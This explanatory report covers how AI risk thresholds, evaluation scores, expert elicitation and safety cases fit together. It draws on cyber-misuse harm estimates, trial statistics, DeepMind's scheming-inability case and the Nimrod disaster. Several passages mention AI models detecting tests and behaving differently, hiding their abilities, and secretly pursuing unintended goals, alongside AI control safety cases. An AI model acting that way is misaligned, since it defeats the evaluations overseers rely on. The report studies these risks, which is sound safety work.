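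*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new risk reports make Anthropic more transparent, but they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, it has to commission a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, and that review may stay private. A third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

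Developers also argue that they can't specify tests and safeguards far in advance because the technology changes too quickly, and the record of abandoned tests and buffers supports them. This is a reason to keep the method flexible, but not the acceptable level of risk. A country can keep the same safety target for its buildings while engineers improve their calculations. Stelling and colleagues object in particular to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in promises about pausing development, where the need to allow for better science wouldn't explain the vagueness.

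A third reason is that developers control much of what makes a model dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how it tests the safeguards, and whether it is willing or required to hold the model back (Amodei, 2026). Developers must therefore take part in measuring and reducing risk, but this doesn't give them any special standing to decide how much of it other people should bear, and Amodei himself wants legislation.

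Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. It also recommends that countries align their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, but they want companies to start experimenting with thresholds now.

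## Can an AI evaluation report risk without deciding what is acceptable?

A regulator who sets a risk limit for AI needs an estimate of risk to compare with it, but evaluations mostly produce test scores. Researchers have started to build models that turn scores into estimates of harm, mainly for cyberattacks, where both crime statistics and realistic tests exist. Evaluators can do most of this work without knowing the regulator's limit. But a few settings that look technical, such as how many times they run a test, can make the assessment much stricter or more lenient.

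### From a test score to a limit

One test gives an AI model the task of taking over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all of them in 6 of 10 attempts. Someone who wants to know whether that is acceptable has to get through four more stages:

| From | To | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Capability | How many attempts to run, and how much computing power and what tools to allow |
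| Capability | Success in the real world | Which attackers and defences to assume, and how well the safeguards work |
| Success | Expected harm | How many people will try, which losses count, and what would have happened without AI |
| Expected harm | A verdict | How much harm is acceptable |

Only the last row is explicitly a decision about acceptable risk. The other rows call for estimates, but evaluators often have several defensible options, which don't all lead to the same verdict.

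### A billion dollars a year

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, carried out the whole calculation for cyber misuse. They wanted a common minimum standard, so that companies wouldn't feel pressure to match the weakest threshold among their competitors. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. The researchers then multiply this by an exposure factor for the form of release, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers.

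For example, they assume that criminals make 50,000 serious ransomware attempts on large companies a year, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of these additional attempts would succeed, as in the test. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year.

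They compare this with $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's SB 53. Dividing 1 by 67.9 gives 0.0147, so safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it is under public access. Their estimates for different forms of release are:

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
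| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factors vary within a row because vetting keeps out amateurs much better than it keeps out foreign intelligence services.

Anterola and colleagues call these results illustrative. They chose the exposure factors themselves, without a source, and also chose the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The required exposure is 1.5 percent at $500 billion, but that uncertainty alone could put it anywhere between 0.7 and 7.4 percent. They then split the $500 billion among the ten kinds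 of attack so that the parts would add up to the total.

The verdict on public access is fairly robust, because the estimate of added harm would have to be 68 times too high to change it. If the exposure factors in the row for vetted customers are about three times too low, however, the added harm exceeds $1 billion, which makes that verdict fragile. The researchers therefore offer the 1.5 percent figure as a target for auditors, who would have to measure how often unsuitable customers pass identity checks and how often users get around the safeguards.

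Some of the choices are hard to spot. The $12 billion for ransomware covers only new attempts. If existing gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, the added harm would be $32 billion. The success rate is also in doubt. Multiplying expert estimates for each stage of a similar attack gives about 8 percent, a seventh of the test result, and the researchers do not resolve the discrepancy.

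The test score also has surprisingly little effect on the total. In the same calculation, an AI model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion a year, because most of the added harm comes from simple, high-volume crime such as email fraud. Raising the score from zero to 6 out of 10 increases that figure by only 36 percent. The researchers hold their estimates for simple crime constant in this comparison, although a weaker model would presumably help less with that too. Still, an official who saw only the score would learn little about most of the estimated harm.

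### Annual totals and single disasters

SB 53 refers to $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is an annual total calculated from a baseline that includes spending on cyber defence. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

A model could exceed an annual limit of $1 billion many times over while rarely causing the kind of disaster that the law describes. The largest item in the paper's total is $19.2 billion from stolen accounts, which is 1.92 million incidents at $10,000 each, all far below the statutory figure. Only two of the ten kinds of attack average more than $1 billion of damage per incident, and on the paper's inputs, public access to the model would add one such incident about every 380 years. The true rate would be higher, since attacks that usually cost less can occasionally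 cost far more.

$1 billion is also very strict as an annual limit. It is 0.2 percent of the assumed cost of cybercrime, so good translation software might exceed the limit by helping fraudsters write to people in other countries.

A regulator concerned about ordinary victims needs the total annual harm, while one concerned about a long power grid failure needs the probability of a single large incident. Evaluators who report only one of these figures are deciding which harm counts. They make a similar decision when they leave out benefits. This calculation omits AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from simpler crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

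### A threshold hidden in the number of trials

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. They don't base this trigger on the dollar figures. To guard against flukes, they use a confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. The trigger is met when the lower end of the exact interval is above zero.

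This sounds like a demand for solid evidence, but any success at all is enough. A single success in ten attempts gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 45 percent. The lower end can't be zero, because a model with a true rate of zero would never succeed. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and the chance of that depends on the number of trials. For a true success rate p and n independent trials, it is

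1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True success rate | 10 trials | 50 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An evaluator who runs 10 trials will usually miss a model with a 5 percent success rate, while one who runs 50 will catch it more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers want the number of trials fixed in advance so that a company can't stop as soon as it likes the result, but they don't say what the number should be. Although they chose zero as the boundary partly because anyone who picked 5 percent would have to defend that figure, whoever chooses the number of trials still decides, in effect, how high a success rate is acceptable.

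An authority could instead set the rate openly, for example by having the trigger fire when the lower end of the interval is above 5 percent. That takes at least three successes in 10 trials or seven in 50. A model with a true rate of 20 percent has a 32 percent chance of firing the trigger in 10 trials and a 90 percent chance in 50. A model with a true rate of 5 percent or less has at most a 2.5 percent chance, regardless of the number of trials. Extra trials now make the test more accurate without tightening the limit.

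The computing budget matters in the same way. The proposal allows each attempt 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. In earlier tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times might therefore succeed for a criminal who can pay for more tokens. Repeating the test can also change the result. An earlier report on Mythos Preview recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts, not 6, and the difference could be due to chance.

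The paper's threshold for automated AI research is met when a company's models improve at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months. The paper uses this as a common minimum because it produces 12 months of progress beyond the trend, the same as Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace for a year. The paper calculates that the models leading up to Mythos Preview improved about 2.7 times faster than the trend over 134 days, so they didn't meet the threshold. If that pace continued for a year, it would produce 20 months of extra progress but still not meet the threshold, because the pace would remain below five times the trend.

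### What a run of failures can rule out

A regulator may want evidence that a failure is rare enough, rather than a reason to raise an alarm. Medicine has a simple formula for this, called the rule of three. If none of n patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. The rule works because a side effect with a rate of p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of never appearing among n patients, and that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how companies use the rule to meet regulatory requirements on side effects that never appeared in their trials.

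An evaluator needs about 30,000 failure-free trials to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. Running the simulated network attack 30,000 times, at 100 million tokens per attempt, would take 3 trillion tokens. Shorter tests, such as checking whether a filter blocks a dangerous request, take far fewer tokens to repeat.

A model that fails every attempt in a small test may still have a substantial success rate. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5 percent for three models that never completed the simulated attack in 10 or 15 attempts. At 95 percent confidence, ten failures in ten attempts exclude only rates above 26 percent, and it would take 59 straight failures to exclude rates above 5 percent. These models completed at most half of the 32 steps on average, which is separate evidence against a high success rate.

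The 95 percent confidence level is also a choice. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for other levels. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 trials without a failure at 99 percent confidence, but only about 9,200 at 60 percent. Choosing a level means deciding how much risk of wrongly ruling out that failure rate is acceptable, a problem known as inductive risk. Judging whether the rate itself is acceptable also requires an estimate of how often people will use the system. If criminals send a filter 100,000 dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lets about ten through, and an official has to decide whether that is tolerable.

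All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one request provide much weaker evidence than 30,000 different requests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a trial may record no side effects because nobody looked hard enough. An AI model may also detect a test and behave differently in it, much as Volkswagen's software did, and no number of trials fixes that problem.

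### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Tests can't show how many criminals will use a model or how much damage they'll do. In nuclear power, where data on accidents are also scarce, engineers ask experts for estimates. SaferAI has adapted this approach to AI.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the effect of AI on risk. Analysts choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, target and method. Using crime data and case studies, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage if attackers had no AI. Then they choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

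A computer combines the answers by drawing a value for each quantity from the range that an expert considers plausible, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. The result is a spread of possible harm. Evaluators can use it to make statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90 percent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion" without deciding whether $1 billion is too much.

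The analysts also checked whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium businesses, nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts took part. The scenario had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

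The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success, and their disagreement about the first two grew with the difficulty of the task the AI could solve. Experts far from the group's average should arguably have been less confident, but some weren't. One gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Another apparently overlooked the starting value and estimated a number with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

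Because experts are scarce, the researchers used a language model for the other eight scenarios and had it play five specialists. On the scenario that the humans had also estimated, its probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. A company could therefore bring an estimate under a regulator's limit just by choosing who makes it.

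The language model's answers also implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the harm in two scenarios. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's narrow ranges, which left out the rare large losses that the baseline included. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Even when experts give good answers, someone has to choose how to summarise them. Suppose eight experts expect $10 million of added damage a year and a ninth expects $1 billion. The mean is $120 million and the median is $10 million, so if the limit is $100 million, a model fails on the mean and passes on the median. In the study, too, a few very high outcomes pulled the mean of the experts' simulated results above the range that contained the middle half of them. The mean is the better guide to total losses over many years, but in the nine-expert example it depends almost entirely on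 one person's estimate.

Rare, enormous losses are the hardest to account for. The method probably underestimates them because the experts gave ranges for average harm, and people find it difficult to include extreme events in an average. The researchers suggest modelling such events separately and note that officials may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

### Updating the estimate

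An estimate from a panel of experts soon goes out of date as AI improves and defenders adapt. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes a way to revise the estimate without starting again. The paper objects that most companies' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs with vague terms such as "meaningful" and no clear baseline.

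They use a Bayesian network, as do the SaferAI researchers. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones affect which others and a table of probabilities for each. When new evidence arrives, a computer updates the probabilities for every quantity connected to it.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model gives criminals real help. If it does, the chance of more than $1 billion in added losses next year is 10 percent, and if it doesn't, the chance is 1 percent. The overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8 percent. The model then passes a test that 90 percent of truly helpful models pass, along with 30 percent of the others. The chance that it gives real help rises to

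(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43 percent

and the overall risk rises to 4.9 percent. A regulator with a limit of 3 percent would now step in, while one with a limit of 5 percent would not. Both can see which probability to challenge if they doubt the result.

Filling in the tables is the hard part. Jackson and colleagues work through phishing, in which fraudsters send deceptive messages, and collect evidence without assigning probabilities. In one experiment they cite, 54 percent of people clicked on a link in a message that AI had researched and written for them. Messages from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages achieved 12 percent. This evidence is useful, but someone still has to estimate how many clicks lead to a loss. Many of the available figures come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in the subject.

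The proposal acknowledges that defining "intolerable" risk is "a societal, not statistical, challenge", but it also suggests that the network's final result could take values such as low, medium, high and intolerable. To build such a network, the analysts would have to decide where "intolerable" begins, and everyone who later used it would be relying on their threshold. They could avoid setting that threshold by having the network report harm in dollars or deaths instead.

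### When there is no number to report

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate. Analysts can check their cybercrime estimates against records because cybercrime happens constantly. But there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed a success rate and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but they have no data to check their answers against.

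The tests also have gaps. An attack would have to succeed at several stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others on materials and practical skill. AI models already do very well on many tests of knowledge, but if another stage has a 1 percent chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1 percent chance, however good the information is. The researchers found no test that covers every stage, still separates stronger models from weaker ones, and has been confirmed by other groups.

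The closest examples are Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts. Scores with Claude Opus 4 were 1.82 times those without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, and the samples were small, so both the decline and the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be noise.

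An evaluator who invents a number to fill this gap does the regulator a disservice, but the regulator still has to act. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5 in 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its High level for biological risk, but treated the model as High as a precaution. That may well have been sensible, but it was a decision about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty, which OpenAI could not have settled with any test result.

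### What a report should contain

Authorities with different limits can use the same report if it gives them estimates instead of a verdict. Suppose evaluators report these figures for a model:

| Form of release | Average added harm per year | Yearly chance of one incident above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | $3 billion | 2% |
| Vetted customers | $200 million | 0.3% |

One authority limits the average harm to $500 million a year, so it allows access only for vetted customers. Another accepts up to a 5 percent chance of a billion-dollar incident and allows public access. A third accepts no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident and allows neither kind of access. None of them has to repeat a test or ask what the evaluators meant by "severe".

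To leave the limit to regulators, the report has to give harm per year and per incident, in deaths and in money, along with the chance that harm exceeds each of several amounts. It should show both the total risk and the part that AI adds, because some authorities will limit one and some the other. It also needs separate results for each form of release, with and without safeguards, since a regulator may be able to require a safeguard but can't change what the model is capable of.

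The report should also include raw test results, because "the model did not reach the threshold" is useless to anyone with a different threshold. A reader who sees "no successes in 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens each" can work out that the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and decide whether to ask for more trials. The evaluators should include every version of the test they ran, because otherwise a company could repeat it until it got a favourable result.

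For each input to the harm estimate, readers need to know whether someone measured it, an expert estimated it or the evaluators assumed it. Anterola and colleagues do this well in a table that sorts their main inputs by the kind of evidence behind them. The report should also show each expert's answers separately and, for cyber misuse, how the result changes if the exposure factors are different or if existing criminals also use the model.

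Evaluators should state the smallest risk their methods can detect. If an authority's limit is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the evaluators have run 300 trials without a failure, they can rule out only rates above 1 in 100. The authority then has to approve the model, refuse it or pay for about 29,700 more trials, and it should announce its choice before the results come in.

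## How would a safety case use a limit set by someone else?

Evaluators can estimate how much harm a model might do, but somebody still has to show that a particular system stays within an authority's limit. A developer can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. Engineers fix the formula in a driving rule such as RSS and leave the numbers open, whereas with a safety case an authority can fix the numbers and let the developer choose the model and the argument.

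### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the filter blocks at least 99 percent of dangerous requests". The evidence might be a test in which 40 of 10,000 dangerous requests got through. The argument explains why that result supports the claim, for instance because the test requests resemble the ones criminals will send. Without the argument, readers have no reason to expect the filter to do as well outside the test.

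Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim, or goal, goes in a rectangle at the top. Parallelograms below it hold strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Circles at the bottom, called solutions, refer to evidence such as a test report. Other shapes hold definitions and assumptions, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. Readers can work down from the top and check at each step whether the smaller goals, if true, are enough to establish the larger one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation by 2014.

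### A top claim with blanks

An authority could write the top claim in advance and leave blanks in it:

*In setting C, the yearly probability of harm H from system S is below T, with confidence γ.*

| Blank | Example | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| C, the setting | Vetted companies, using the model on the developer's servers | The developer, though the authority may allow only some settings |
| H, the harm | One incident that costs more than $1 billion | The authority |
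| S, the system | The model with its tools, filters and monitoring | The developer |
| T, the limit | 1 in 1,000 | The authority |
| γ, the confidence | 99 percent | The authority |

The authority could derive the limit T in any of the usual ways, such as from Britain's tolerability bands, and the developer could estimate the risk with an expected-harm model. If the authority sets T but doesn't define the harm H, the developer can meet the limit by defining the harm narrowly. The confidence γ covers the whole argument, whereas the 95 percent confidence that evaluators attach to a test result accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for the possibility that the test measures the wrong thing.

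### Dividing the limit

The developer then has to share out T among the smaller claims. Suppose T is 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000, and the developer can think of three ways for the system to cause a billion-dollar incident:

- A customer misuses the model: below 4 in 10,000.
- Somebody steals the model: below 4 in 10,000.
- The model causes the harm without anyone intending it: below 1 in 10,000.
- Something happens that nobody has thought of: 1 in 10,000, held in reserve.

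The shares add up to T, so the top claim holds if each smaller claim does. The authority can let the developer set most of the shares, since the developer knows where risk is easiest to reduce. The authority has more reason to set the reserve itself, because the developer would gain by setting it to zero and no test can show that the list is complete.

When several safeguards all have to fail, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose one dangerous group applies for access each year, vetting misses it 1 time in 50, and the filters then fail 1 time in 50. The risk is 1 in 2,500, which equals the first share. But this assumes the failures are independent. A group skilled enough to fool the vetting may also be good at evading filters. If such groups get past the filters 1 time in 5, the risk is 1 in 250, ten times the share.

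### When the argument may be wrong

All these figures assume that the argument is sound. Let r be the risk if it is, R the risk if it isn't, and q the chance that it isn't. The overall risk is

(1 − q)r + qR

Suppose a developer shows a risk of one in a million, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000. Almost all of it comes from the doubt. If the developer did more work and showed a risk of one in a billion instead, the total would fall by only about 0.2 percent. Reducing the doubt helps much more:

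| Chance that the argument is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 500 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |

If a limit has no confidence requirement, a more dangerous system can therefore pass while a safer one fails. For example, if the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a second developer shows a risk of 1 in 20,000, with only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the second developer fails and the first passes, although the first system is about eight times as dangerous overall.

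Requiring 95 percent confidence wouldn't change that result, because the first developer meets that requirement. If the risk is 1 in 100 when the argument fails, the authority would have to require more than 99.9 percent confidence to keep the overall risk below 1 in 100,000. It could also apply the limit to the overall risk and ask the developer to state q and R. For an argument that relies on safeguards, R may be close to what Ziosi and colleagues call inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, which evaluators can estimate separately.

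Developers can also reduce the doubt by adding a second argument that would fail for different reasons. If the two arguments are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25 percent, which brings the overall risk to about 1 in 38,000. But if both assume that the model isn't hiding its abilities in tests, and there is a 1 percent chance that it is, the overall risk can't fall below about 1 in 10,000.

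### What published AI cases leave blank

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think most AI safety cases share a name with those in other industries but use too little of their method. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as one part of the evidence. AI researchers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In one template for cyberattack risk, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two.

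An influential early framework for AI safety cases defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question whether a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm, and they ask who should decide. They want regulators, users and developers to settle how much risk to tolerate. But they also say the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and in their view developers already do this implicitly when they publish safety documents.

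For extreme harms, they rely on the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. This doesn't solve the problem they raise. If human extinction counts as an infinite harm, as they suggest it might, no safety measure would be too expensive and the developer could never release anything, so someone still has to choose a T. Their sample case has the top goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", which includes neither a probability nor a level of confidence.

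The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped write at least five papers on safety cases in 2025. Some sketch how to argue that a company can control an untrustworthy model or that its safeguards prevent misuse. Feakins and colleagues find that the vast majority of such analyses are qualitative. If an authority set the limit T at 1 in 1,000, a qualitative analysis would provide no number to compare with it.

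In 2025, Google DeepMind published a fuller case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation, and its tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument that took about four person-months.

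The reviewers found that DeepMind had left nearly every term unspecified. It hadn't made clear whether S was the bare model or included tools and memory, or whether C, which it called "internal deployment", meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It gave no T or γ. It also didn't define severe harm, and had said elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. That division of labour is reasonable, but society hadn't decided, so the reviewers supplied their own H: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

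A developer can't finish an argument like DeepMind's until someone has set H, because the choice of H affects whether the argument works at all. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. If H starts at $1 billion, the CrowdStrike accident contradicts DeepMind's assumption but the Knight Capital one doesn't, and if H starts at $100 billion, neither does.

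The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They used words rather than numerical probabilities, which they thought were too subjective. This is a serious problem for any authority that wants to set γ at 99 percent, because experienced assessors may refuse to say whether a case meets it. The reviewers held DeepMind to a high standard for what may have been only a research exercise, and they praised the company for presenting its argument unusually clearly.

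Leaving a risk limit undefined also makes a safety case harder for customers to reuse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The paper tries to reuse DeepMind's safety case as one component of the company's own. This meant replacing "severe harm" with a quantified threshold, and the new case couldn't simply inherit DeepMind's claim about human oversight. It also had to address faulty code in robots that customers already own, which the company can't remove by switching off the agent. A manufacturer with its own limit can allocate a share of it to the AI supplier only if the supplier states a risk for the same harm. The paper notes that AI developers don't currently offer customers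 such cases.

### A proof with an open specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing much of a safety case's argument with mathematics. In this scheme, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't, assuming that the world model is right. The AI system can remain a black box if a "gatekeeper" checks its output and blocks anything that lacks a valid proof.

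This proposal comes closer than any other in AI to a fixed technical model with an open limit. The specification is supposed to contain society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. These criteria could take the form of a curve that sets H and T together by giving the tolerable frequency for events of each size, such as 1 in 100 a year for a loss of $1 billion and 1 in 10,000 a year for $100 billion.

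A safety argument based on a proof is still open to doubt because its world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof meets its specification over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps and 37 percent over 10,000.

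Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that good enough world models are possible, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules and nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the scheme, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be safe without being precise. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if damage starts at 60. However, using a cautious model also rules out harmless things. Ammann proposes screening synthetic DNA by checking whether any protein it codes for could help a virus enter a human cell, and accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

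In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that this kind of biological modelling is about a thousand years beyond current science. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds adds that advocates plan to monitor systems for surprises after release, which would be pointless if they had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but it is less damaging to the method, since engineers whose proof depends on a model have good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

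Writing the specification is harder for an authority than setting T. Officials can agree on a T of one in a million, but someone must also define "harm" in formal logic. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases, and whoever writes the definition decides those cases. The division works best when the authority can provide a list. Steve Omohundro, who helped write the scheme, suggests that a biosafety board list the DNA sequences that are safe to make, and that engineers build a synthesis machine that provably makes nothing else. The board must still determine that the listed sequences are harmless, but the proof requires no model of the human body.

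*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included this family of methods in its research agenda. The largest practical effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. The programme aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA (2025) said in November that it had stopped the machine-learning part because ordinary AI progress would probably soon provide many of the abilities it had planned to fund.

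*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, moves the £18 million for that work to mathematical tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is still undecided who fills in the specification, and the programme includes research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risk. AI progress makes this question more pressing because, as machines take over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

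### A case written to confirm a conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explains that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

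Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. With proper care, its writers would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from the mid-air refuelling equipment, and the aircraft would not have been lost. They had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even 30 years without a fire of this kind would not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an almost 10 percent chance of one each year across the fleet.

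An external limit wouldn't have prevented this, and can even give the writers a target to aim for. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a developer's first estimate is 1 in 4,000. If the developer finds plausible reasons to cut each of three inputs by 30 percent, the estimate falls to about 1 in 11,700 and the system passes. None of the three changes has to look dishonest. As with repeated tests, an authority could ask to see every version and the reason for each change.

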